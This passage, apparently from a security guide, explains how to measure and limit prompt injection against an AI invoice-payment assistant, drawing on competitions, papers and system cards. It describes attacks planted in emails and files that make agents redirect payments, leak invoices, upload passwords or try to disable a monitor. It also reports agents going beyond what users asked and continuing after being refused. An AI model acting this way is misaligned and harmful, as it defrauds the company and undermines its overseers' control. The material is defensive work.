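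After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models from the competition and two others. The attacks worked 2.5% of the time against Opus 4.5, 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two added models. The lower rate for Gemini 3 Pro suggests that Google made its models more resistant between versions.

Attacks that had beaten the toughest model often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5, and 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5. The 2.5% for Opus 4.5 looks better than it should because only 44 of the 2,679 attacks had originally beaten that model. A tester who tries attacks collected from a weak model on a strong one will find few weaknesses, even if the strong model has many.

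All these rates are for models rather than finished products. The organisers asked vendors to switch off any filters they normally add, and turned off extended reasoning for most models. Competitors had more information than most real attackers but could not attack over several turns. Dziemian and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice.

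### Attacks written by other models

A small company that can't recruit hundreds of attackers can have a language model write the attacks. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr tried this on 80 AgentDojo cases in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Their more successful method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), uses one model to write several versions of the planted text. The target agent responds to each version, and a judge model scores how far the agent complied. The program keeps the most promising versions and has the first model revise them, for up to five rounds.

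TAP succeeded in about 45% of trials against Qwen3-4B, a small model with public weights, and in less than 5% against GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025. The researchers ran the whole search four times and also counted the cases it broke at least once. TAP broke about 14% of cases when it wrote a separate attack for each one, and 30% when it wrote general attacks that could carry any goal. The average success rate per trial was almost the same for both approaches (4.5% and 4.7%), so it did not show that the general attacks broke about twice as many cases.

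None of the general attacks that TAP developed on office, bank and Slack tasks worked against GPT-5 on travel tasks. This is less alarming than CAISI's finding that attacks carried over to all the other environments, but the two experiments used different models and different kinds of attacker.

Attacks written for a small model didn't carry over to GPT-5 either. The other method, GCG, uses the target model's internal calculations to change individual tokens, so it can be run only on models whose weights are public. Its attacks succeeded in about 24% of trials on Qwen3-4B and in fewer than 1% on GPT-5. To beat a leading commercial model, an attacker probably has to practise on that model, which anyone who buys access can do.

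The measured success rate also depends on which model writes the attacks. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with the smaller GPT-5-mini as the writer, the general attacks succeeded against GPT-5 in only 0.4% of trials, down from 4.7%. A company that tests with a weaker attacker may record less than a tenth of the rate a stronger one would find. A search for a single case took about 36 minutes, so the stronger test is practical for a few important scenarios.

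### Rates that developers publish

Many developers report injection tests in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's cards have unusually detailed results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, in 129 browser scenarios. It also reports a more general test from Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, in which attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

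Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, whose system card also covers prompt injection. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a buyer needs to know both which model the developer tested and which safeguards were active.

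TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attackers typed their instructions into the chat, but failed more often when the instructions arrived through tools and outside content. Only the second result is relevant to the invoice assistant. The competition's reruns are a useful outside measurement of Google's models, but they cover only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, so a company using a later version would have to test it separately.

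The success rate of attacks on a single model can vary widely with the environment, the safeguards and the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, attacks in a coding environment never succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the 200-attempt rate was 57.1%. If every attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, nearly all attacks would have succeeded long before the 200th attempt, so some cases must have been much harder than others.

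| Model | Rate | What the percentage counts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | Competitors' attempts that caused the harm and, in most scenarios, hid it |
| GPT-5 | 4.7% | Trials of general attacks that TAP wrote |
| GPT-5 | 30% | AgentDojo cases that those attacks broke at least once in four runs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | Attacks on a graphical interface that succeeded by the 200th attempt, without safeguards |
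| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Attacks in Gray Swan's test that succeeded within 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | Successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios |

The rates in this table differ mostly because the tests differ. Comparisons over time are difficult too, because developers replace tests that have become too easy. Anthropic, for instance, based part of its claim that Claude Sonnet 5 resists injection better than Sonnet 4.6 on a new benchmark. The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is more informative because both models faced the same Gray Swan test with the same number of attempts.

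A company can use published rates to shortlist models, but not as the success rate in its own risk assessment, because no developer has tested those models with the company's instructions, tools and suppliers.

### What six hijackings in 400 trials mean

The invoice assistant's attack success rate was 6 in 400, or 1.5%. With so few hijackings, luck has a large effect on the result. The 95% confidence interval, calculated with Wilson's method for proportions, is about 0.7% to 3.2%, which is roughly the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well.

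If each attempt has a 1.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.985¹⁰, or about 14%. The ends of the confidence interval give about 7% and 28%. For the 14 attempts a year that the company estimated from its mailbox, the chance is about 19%. Few managers would call that negligible, because a successful attempt could redirect every payment meant for a large supplier.

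These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. But if all six hijackings came from one of the 40 emails, which the company ran with ten requests each, then that email worked six times out of ten and the other 39 never worked. An attacker who sent the successful email ten times would almost certainly hijack the agent at least once, while one who kept sending any of the others might never succeed. The 14% is right only for an attacker who picks one of the 40 emails at random each time, and real attackers have good reason to reuse an email that works.

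This grouping also makes the confidence interval too narrow if the company treats the 400 attacks as independent, because it has tested only 40 emails. If one of the 40 works, the estimated share of emails that work is 2.5%, with a 95% interval from about 0.4% to 13%. Before calculating anything, the company should look at which emails succeeded and write variations on them.

A result of zero needs similar caution. Suppose the company switches to a newer model, runs 300 trials and sees no hijackings. If the true rate were 1%, it would still see none about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 1%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives approximately this bound. At a rate of 1%, an attacker with 50 independent attempts would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

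By the same approximation, Anthropic's published result of 0% over 129 browser scenarios is consistent with up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios being vulnerable, if the 129 are a fair sample. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns more generally that seeing no failures in the company's alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

Very low hijacking rates are almost impossible to demonstrate by running trials. If a company wanted to relax its access controls because the chance of a hijacking was one in a million, it would need about three million independent trials without a single hijacking. Even then, the result would apply only to attacks like those tested.

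### Choosing a test and spotting a flattering one

A fixed set of attacks is easy to rerun, so the company can test the assistant with its 40 emails whenever the model, the operator's prompt or a tool changes, and see whether anything has become worse. But this doesn't show how the assistant would cope with an attacker who studies it. To test that, the company needs people or a program to revise the attacks after each failed attempt, at least before the assistant first handles real money and after any major change. This step is worth keeping because Nasr and colleagues used such adaptive attacks to break defences that had done well against fixed ones.

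The company also has to decide whether it is testing the model or the whole system. Suppose it removes the assistant's permission to edit the supplier register and repeats the 400 trials. The model again writes the attacker's tool call six times, and the payment program rejects all six. The success rate is 1.5% for the model and 0% for the system, and both numbers belong in the results. The system's rate shows what an attacker could achieve now, while the model's rate shows how much the company depends on the payment program, which matters if somebody later restores the permission. The system's zero is also stronger evidence than the zero in 300, because it comes from a rule that the company can inspect.

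Results should be separate for each scenario. If the company pooled its six scenarios, frequent success at planting a false note might hide rare success at stealing invoices, or the other way round. Each scenario also needs its own loss estimate and number of attempts, which a pooled average doesn't provide. These details will also be useful for the record of security testing that NIST's AI RMF calls for under MEASURE 2.7.

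The user tasks should be designed as carefully as the attacks. If every instruction in the test emails is hostile, an assistant can score well by ignoring them all, even though in real use it should follow reasonable ones, such as a supplier's request to quote a reference number. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, that includes helpful instructions from third parties and longer tasks. The company can likewise put ordinary supplier requests in its test mailbox and check that the assistant follows them.

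Some low hijacking rates result from faults in the attacks. In AgentDojo, an attack that addressed the model and user in general terms succeeded 45.8% of the time against GPT-4o. When the attack addressed GPT-4o as Claude, the rate fell to 23.7%. A tester who reuses attacks written for another product without changing the names could mistake the lower rate for better resistance. Models used to generate attacks may also refuse to write them. Before Hofer and colleagues reworded GPT-5-mini's instructions, 37% of its searches ended with an empty attack, and some of its attacks contained warnings not to trust them. A tester should read a sample of the attacks before trusting a low rate.

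AI judges can distort the rate too. When Hofer and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts on GPT-5 with AgentDojo's own checks, only 29% of the attacks that the judge called successful had worked. Such errors make an agent look more vulnerable than it is, while missed hijackings would make it look safer, and a reader can't tell from the percentage alone which has happened. A model can also be involved in running its own tests. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for the model's own evaluations while under time pressure. That doesn't show that the results were wrong, but a buyer has good reason to give more weight to a test that the model being examined had no part in running.

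## Setting what the agent may do: identity, permissions and approval

When the company removed the invoice assistant's permission to edit the supplier register, the attacks fooled the model as often as before, but no bank account in it changed. Limiting an agent mostly means making decisions like that one. The easiest place to start is with whose authority the agent uses, because its permissions, confinement and approvals all depend on that.

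NIST's SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), has controls for each of these steps, and its wording suits agents despite its age. AC-6, the least-privilege control, applies to "processes acting on behalf of users" as well as to users, according to the copy in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*. A company that cites the catalogue should say which release it used, since NIST still amends it and published release 5.2.0 in August 2025.

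### The agent's own account or the user's

The assistant signs in with logins the company copied from an accounts clerk. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, calls sharing credentials a bad idea in all contexts. The payment program logs each payment under the clerk's name, so nobody can tell afterwards whether the clerk or the assistant made it.

The company could give the assistant its own account. The log would then record the assistant's actions under its own name, and the company could cut off its access without locking out the clerk. But every employee who can talk to the assistant could then use its permissions. A warehouse worker with no right to see invoices could ask the assistant to fetch one, making the assistant a confused deputy inside the company.

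Alternatively, the assistant could use delegated authority, meaning that it acts for whichever employee made the request and each system checks that employee's rights. The warehouse worker then gains no extra access by using the assistant. But if an outsider's hostile email enters the context during the clerk's task, it could still cause the assistant to misuse the clerk's authority.

A better design combines the two, so that each request identifies both the assistant and the employee. A request should succeed only if the assistant's account allows the action, the employee may take it and the task needs it. NIST recommends that agents have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the person or system operating them, which is close to the first two conditions. In SP 800-53, the IA family covers identification and authentication, including IA-2 for an organisation's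 users, IA-9 for services and IA-5 for managing passwords, keys and tokens.

If the assistant processes an email as soon as it arrives, no employee has asked it to, so it isn't acting on any user's authority. The company should run such tasks under an account limited to reading email and writing drafts.

### Short-lived tokens

OAuth is a standard that lets a program act for someone without learning their password. For the invoice assistant, it could work like this:

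1. The clerk signs in to the company's authorisation server and starts a task.
2. The server issues a token, a piece of data that identifies the assistant and the clerk, lists what the holder may do (its scopes) and expires after, say, 15 minutes.
3. The software around the model attaches the token to each tool call. The token never enters the model's context, so the model can't be talked into revealing it.
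4. The mail server or payment program checks the token before it acts.

A scope might let the assistant read email but not send or delete it. Many scopes are much coarser than a company needs. For example, a scope that simply allows payments doesn't limit who can be paid. NIST points to an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which allows more specific permissions, such as one payment to one account.

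A short lifetime mainly protects against theft. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them, and NIST notes that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. Another extension, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, ties a token to a secret key, so a thief needs both. If an attacker hijacks the assistant during those 15 minutes, the request comes from the rightful holder of a valid token, so neither measure helps and only a narrow scope limits the damage.

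### NIST's concept paper on agent identity

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products, asked for comments on a possible project about agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying existing identity standards to agents that organisations run internally. It lists OAuth, the Model Context Protocol (a common way to connect agents to tools, which relies on OAuth) and SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities. The project would also cover delegating a user's access, linking an agent's actions to its identity in logs, and tracking where prompts and data came from.

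Its scope has notable gaps. It excludes outside agents from untrusted sources, and also retrieval-augmented generation, the method Copilot used in the EchoLeak attack.

The paper consists largely of questions, including how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict its actions at deployment, and which controls can limit the damage after a prompt injection succeeds. These are the right questions for the invoice assistant, but a company can't cite the paper for answers.

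The comment period closed on 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports over 600 formal responses. NIST has since published a summary of the comments, opened an online resource hub and begun taking feedback on a rolling basis (NIST, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). *Back to the Future* also draws on the comments, and the problems it raises are mostly familiar from older software: shared logins, long-lived keys, broad access, and programs that run under a person's own account. NIST plans to end the project with a practice guide that includes a worked example, but in early December 2026 it still described the project as a potential one.

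### Fewer tools, read-only access and checked arguments

Removing a permission the agent doesn't need is simpler than managing it. CM-7, least functionality, calls for a system to provide only the functions it needs, and the assistant doesn't need to delete email or edit the register. The company should remove these permissions from the account as well as the tools from the agent's list. If it removed only the tools, an agent that found another way to use the account would still have the permissions.

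Under AC-6, everything left should start as read-only, with permission to write added for a stated reason. Payments clearly need that permission, but a payment to the paper supplier and a payment to a criminal use the same tool and differ only in their arguments, the details the model fills in. Software therefore has to check the arguments of each call, which is one way to meet AC-3, the control on enforcing approved access. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a system for this. A rule for the invoice assistant, in a slightly simplified form of Progent's notation, might be:

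```
allow make_payment
when { supplier == "S-0417" and amount <= 1840 }
fallback return "Payment refused: no matching order."
```

An ordinary program compares each tool call with the rules. It applies "forbid" rules first, then "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. The model receives the refusal as a message, so it can continue the rest of the task. A rule can refer to a call's arguments and to fixed values, but it keeps no running total, so ten payments of £1,840 would all pass. The payment program has to enforce any cap on the total.

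A company can write such rules by hand for an assistant with one job. For general agents, Progent uses a language model to write a policy for each task from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted. The policy may have to change later. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice, and the need to post to Slack becomes clear only when the agent opens the email.

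Progent's model can propose a new policy at that point, but a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares it with the old one. If the new policy allows only tool calls that the old one already allowed, it takes effect at once. Otherwise, it needs approval. A hostile email may trick the model into proposing a dangerous permission, but the permission can't take effect without approval.

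On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on usefulness. On the ASB benchmark, it reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Only 6% of the policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions that would need approval.

In these main tests, however, the researchers approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the 1.0% depended on how well GPT-4o wrote policies. The attack success rate was 2.5% when the first policy stayed unchanged and 0% with careful human review. Attacks aimed at the policy updates, including an automated search, raised the rate only slightly, even with automatic approval. This is good evidence that policies written for each task work on AgentDojo, but the guarantee contributed little to the 1.0% result.

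*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which are easy to get wrong when written by hand. Narrowing a policy can also help an attacker. If the assistant may pay any registered supplier up to £2,000, a dishonest supplier's email could persuade the policy writer to restrict payments to that supplier alone. The solver would accept the change because the new set of permitted payments is smaller. Shi and colleagues say that Progent does not stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. They also left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel.

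### Sandboxes and the operating system

Checking arguments works poorly for an agent that can run commands, because a single command can start a script that does almost anything. Users often make this worse by writing standing rules that allow certain commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about half of the active users of the command-line version of its coding agent had written such rules by June 2026. Many of the rules allowed an interpreter such as Python, which in practice allows any command.

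A sandbox limits the damage by running the agent in a separate environment, with only the files it needs and few network connections. SC-7, boundary protection, covers traffic across the edge of a system. The usual approach is to block all outgoing connections except those on a short list. Each entry needs checking because it may forward requests elsewhere. EchoLeak got data out through an approved Microsoft service that did this. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring.

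The operating system can enforce finer limits. Every program has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or contact a server. Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, use this in a system called Argus, which works on existing Linux agents without changes to their code:

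1. Argus captures the user's request and lists the files and servers it names, along with what the user wants done to each.
2. It allows work inside the task's folder and connections to a list of trusted servers.
3. It pauses any other attempt to send data out, change files elsewhere or delete older files.
4. If a program has read something sensitive, such as a password file, Argus marks the program and whatever receives its data. A marked program can no longer use the general list of trusted servers without a further check.
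5. If fixed rules don't permit a paused action, a second language model judges whether it fits the user's request.
6. If the answer is no, Argus stops only the offending program, and the agent can try another way. After ten such interventions, Argus ends the session.

For example, suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test, and text in a file makes the agent try to upload a cloud password to a stranger's server. Argus lets the agent edit the code, blocks the upload, and leaves the agent running to finish the repair.

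Kashyap and colleagues ran each attack five times and counted it as successful if it worked even once.

| Model | Attack success without Argus | With Argus | False alarms on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 44.1% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

The success rates cover 111 attacks and leave out 15 that tried to shut Argus down, all of which failed. The researchers report a lower rate for GPT-5.1 with Argus, 38.9%, because they include those 15. On average, the agents' task completion rate was only 0.7 percentage points lower with Argus than without it.

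Argus's results varied sharply by type of attack, which the averages don't show. With GPT-5.1, it stopped every attack in the group that made the agent run the attacker's commands, but 80% of those that leaked information after a search still succeeded. A search makes the same requests to the kernel whether it is legitimate or malicious, so the second language model has to decide which it is. Argus therefore works as access control in the clear cases and as a model-based filter in the others, where most of its failures occurred.

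The invoice assistant would gain less from Argus than a coding agent would. It works through a mail server and a payment program, so checks in the kernel would confirm that it was connecting to a permitted server but would not cover who received the email or the money.

### Which actions a person should approve

Some actions are too risky to allow automatically but too useful to forbid. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes blocking dangerous actions first, then allowing low-risk ones, and sending the rest to a person for approval. The choice depends on whether someone can undo the action and how much harm it could do. For the assistant, a person should approve large payments and emails to new addresses, but not order lookups.

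AC-5, separation of duties, has long applied the same principle to staff. According to STIG Viewer, its purpose is to reduce the risk that one person abuses their privileges without an accomplice. The assistant can prepare a large payment and the clerk can release it, while a different employee changes bank details in the register. This separation gives little protection if the clerk reads only the assistant's summary, because an attacker may have influenced the summary too.

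The approval also has to apply to one exact operation. If the clerk approves "pay the paper supplier" and the model fills in the account number afterwards, an attacker can still change the account. The payment program should show the payee, account and amount it will use, store the approval with those values, and refuse the payment if any of them changes or if the approval has already been used.

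Even an exact description of an action may hide the problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Planted text in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name in the request all look right.

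The researchers had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four displays.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
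| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Only 20 people saw each display, so the difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. More information probably helped, but even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

### Approval fatigue

People who see many permission prompts stop reading them. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97% of them. It also had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with one for an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

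Anthropic published these numbers in support of a product that replaces most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may also have been careless because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did far better, but half of the requests they reviewed were unsafe, which gives people a reason to stay alert. In an accounts department where perhaps one request in a thousand is hostile, Anthropic's result is probably the better guide. The automated check is a model that can make mistakes, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

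Fatigue also leads people to switch the prompts off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), failures of user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and prompts with too little information played a part in 31. NIST compares the danger to an attack in which criminals send login requests to someone's phone until the victim taps "approve". A hijacked agent can wear people down in a similar way. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach. The software should stop the task after two or three refusals.

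Asking people to approve a whole plan may work better than asking about every step. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they read the plans. But a plan made before the agent opens a supplier's email can't account for everything the email contains. Another common way to reduce approval prompts is an "always allow" button, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that it quietly widens what the agent may do.

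Standing rules that users write in advance may protect them less than approving each action does. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, though no attacker was involved. People who approved or refused every action blocked 59.6% of those seven, about 20 percentage points more than people who first wrote their own rules. The rule writers had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they usually agreed. An "ask me" rule still leaves the decision to a person who may be tired, so the company should set the rules for clear cases itself.

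### The invoice assistant's policy

The company can now write a policy in which an employee starts each task by choosing a supplier from the register, so the choice doesn't depend on anything in an email.

| Subject | Rule | What enforces it | SP 800-53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Own account, acting for a named employee, with a token that lasts 15 minutes and covers one supplier | Authorisation server | IA-2, IA-5, IA-9 |
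| Mailbox, purchase orders, price list | Read only | Mail, order and file servers | AC-6 |
| Invoice archive | Read only, and only the chosen supplier's invoices | Archive | AC-3, AC-6 |
| Sending email | Only to the chosen supplier's registered address; an employee approves any other recipient | Mail server | AC-3 |
| Payments | Only to the supplier's registered account, and only if the amount and order number match an open order; an employee approves anything that takes the day's total above £2,000 | Payment program | AC-3, AC-5 |
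| Notes | Available only in later tasks for the same supplier, and deleted after 30 days | Note store | AC-6 |
| Deleting email, editing the register, changing orders | No tool and no permission | The systems that hold the data | AC-5, AC-6, CM-7 |
| Network connections | Only to the systems above and the model's provider | Firewall | SC-7 |

The ban on changing orders is easy to overlook. The payment rule relies on the purchase order being right, so an assistant could get around the rule if it could ask the purchasing agent to raise an order's price.

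The six scenarios from the company's inventory show how much the policy achieves if the attacker fully controls the model's output.

| Scenario | What the policy stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen invoices | Emails to outsiders, and searches of other suppliers' invoices | A reply to the chosen supplier that contains a rival's prices from the mailbox |
| Changed bank account | Any edit to the register | A false report that persuades an employee to make the change |
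| False approval | Payment above the order | Payment of a matching invoice for goods that never arrived |
| Fraud passed on | Emails to customers without approval | An email that a tired employee approves |
| Missing evidence | Deletion of the earlier emails | A summary that leaves them out |
| Planted note | Payment above the order | The note itself, which may mislead an employee who asks about prices |

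The policy blocks the attacker's intended action in every scenario except the email to customers, which it leaves to an employee. If someone also checks the day's payments each evening, the company can lose at most £2,000 through payments nobody approved.

Many of the attacks that still get through depend on an employee believing the assistant. The company can reduce this risk with ordinary procedures, such as phoning a supplier on a known number before changing its bank details. But stopping the leak of the rival's prices takes the kind of information-flow rule that AC-4 covers, because the mail server checks who will receive the email but not where its contents came from.

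### What the limits cost

The policy will delay payments to new suppliers and sometimes stop other legitimate work. For example, if a supplier adds an agreed delivery surcharge, the invoice no longer matches the order. If the company makes 40 payments a day and 35 of them match an order and fit under the cap, the clerk has five to check, which is few enough to read each one properly. If 30 of the 40 needed approval, the clerk would probably start approving them without looking, and the company should then correct its orders or raise the cap.

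People who defend strict limits often point out that permissions can vary by task. The token can allow only reading when the clerk asks whether an invoice has arrived, and the next token can add one payment to one supplier when the clerk asks the assistant to pay it. Progent's results support this, since policies written from the user's request alone prevented most of the attacks that had succeeded on AgentDojo, and the agent remained about as useful.

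The reply is weaker when the request is vague. If the clerk says "deal with this morning's post", the permissions the assistant needs depend on emails that anyone could have written. The company can split the job in two. In the first run, the assistant reads and sorts the post without permission to send anything or make payments. The clerk then checks the list and starts a separate payment task for each invoice that should be paid. This takes the clerk a few minutes each morning and prevents a hostile email from determining which permissions the assistant gets.

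## Restricting actions according to where the data came from

Under the invoice assistant's policy, a hostile email could still make the assistant include a rival's prices in a reply to the chosen supplier. An agent that may email anyone is riskier because a stranger whose text it reads can choose both the contents and the recipient.

Information-flow control closes much of this gap. Software labels each piece of data by how far the company trusts its source and who may see it, then checks the labels before each action. A tool call that is allowed when its details came from the clerk can be blocked when they came from a stranger's email.

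In SP 800-53, AC-4 covers this kind of restriction. It regulates where information can travel, "in contrast to who is allowed to access the information", according to STIG Viewer. An optional addition, AC-4(1), comes closest to labelling. Under its wording, reproduced in G5 Cyber Security's *NIST SP 800-53*, an organisation bases its decisions on attributes attached to the information, its source and its destination. NIST's examples mostly concern network traffic, so applying AC-4 to values inside an agent is an interpretation. According to the control's discussion, reprinted in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-4 Mappings*, organisations should also consider how trustworthy the checking mechanism is, which favours a short program over a second language model.

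### Labels and the rules that use them

A trust label marks data as either trusted, such as the clerk's request, or untrusted, such as an email from outside. A secrecy label lists who may read the data. For an email, software can fill in this list from the sender and the recipients.

When a program or model combines several pieces of data, the result gets the strictest combination of their labels. It is trusted only if every input was trusted, and only people who may read every input may read it. If the inputs have reader lists R₁ and R₂, the result has the list R₁ ∩ R₂, the names that appear in both. Dorothy Denning published the mathematics behind such labels in 1976.

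Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply two rules to an agent's tool calls:

- **Trust rule:** a consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the decision to take it and all its details are trusted.
- **Reader rule:** data may leave only if every recipient is on its reader list.

The reader rule stops the leak of the rival's prices. Only the company and the paper supplier may read the paper supplier's email, and only the company and the rival may read the rival's. If the model reads both emails before writing a reply, only the company may read that reply, so the software refuses to send it to the paper supplier. The attacker may still have hijacked the model, but the rule limits what the hijacking can leak. A company can also let an email through if it passes either rule, so that a clerk can deliberately have the assistant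 send a confidential document to an outsider.

### When everything becomes untrusted

Nobody can reliably tell which words in a model's context influenced its output, so the software has to assume that all of them did. Once the assistant has read one outside email, the software treats everything it writes afterwards as untrusted, and the trust rule blocks every payment for the rest of the task.

Costa and colleagues tested this approach in AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. When they added labels and rules to an ordinary agent, no attack succeeded. But even without attacks, the share of banking tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%, and the share of Slack tasks fell from 93.3% to 20.0%.

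One remedy is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a privileged model with tools, a quarantined model without any, and a controller, which is ordinary software. If the clerk asks for a summary of the latest email, they work like this:

1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model, which writes a tool call to fetch the email.
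2. The controller fetches the email and stores it as VAR1. The privileged model sees only the name VAR1.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
4. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to show VAR2 to the clerk.

A planted instruction can reach only the quarantined model, which has no tools to misuse. The privileged model may receive the quarantined model's output directly only if the controller can verify that the output is harmless, for example by checking that it is one of five fixed categories.

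The pattern doesn't protect the summary. A hostile email can make the quarantined model write that the supplier has cancelled an order, and the clerk will read this as the assistant's account. Willison, who called his own solution "pretty bad", also worried about users pasting an attacker's text into their requests, and about the extra complexity, since one programming mistake could let untrusted text reach the privileged model.

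Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another weakness, which Willison (2025) describes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so an instruction in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to the address stored in VAR3, which it never sees.

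### Fixing the plan before reading anything

CaMeL, the DeepMind researchers' design, keeps the two models but also tracks where each value came from. The privileged model reads only the user's request and turns it into a short program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and records which earlier values each new value came from. Before each tool call, it checks that record against a policy. If the policy doesn't allow the call, the system can request the user's approval.

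An email therefore cannot add a step to the program or supply a detail that the policy requires to come from trusted data. This guarantee assumes that the policy is right and that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such designs do not cover hostile tool descriptions, so a company still has to vet the suppliers of its tools.

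*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack within CaMeL's assumptions succeeded. CaMeL needed 2.7 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Its designers also demonstrated two indirect leaks, one using errors that an attacker could trigger.

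The 77% probably overstates how well a fixed plan works, because only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy along the way (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026, *Architecting Secure AI Agents*). *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDyn, which has many such tasks, and CaMeL completed none.

### A false bank account, value by value

The changed-bank-account scenario shows how the labels work in practice. Someone posing as the paper supplier emails an invoice with a new account number. To isolate what the labels contribute, suppose the payment program accepts any account. The clerk chooses supplier S-0417 and asks the assistant to pay this morning's invoice, and the privileged model writes this program:

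```
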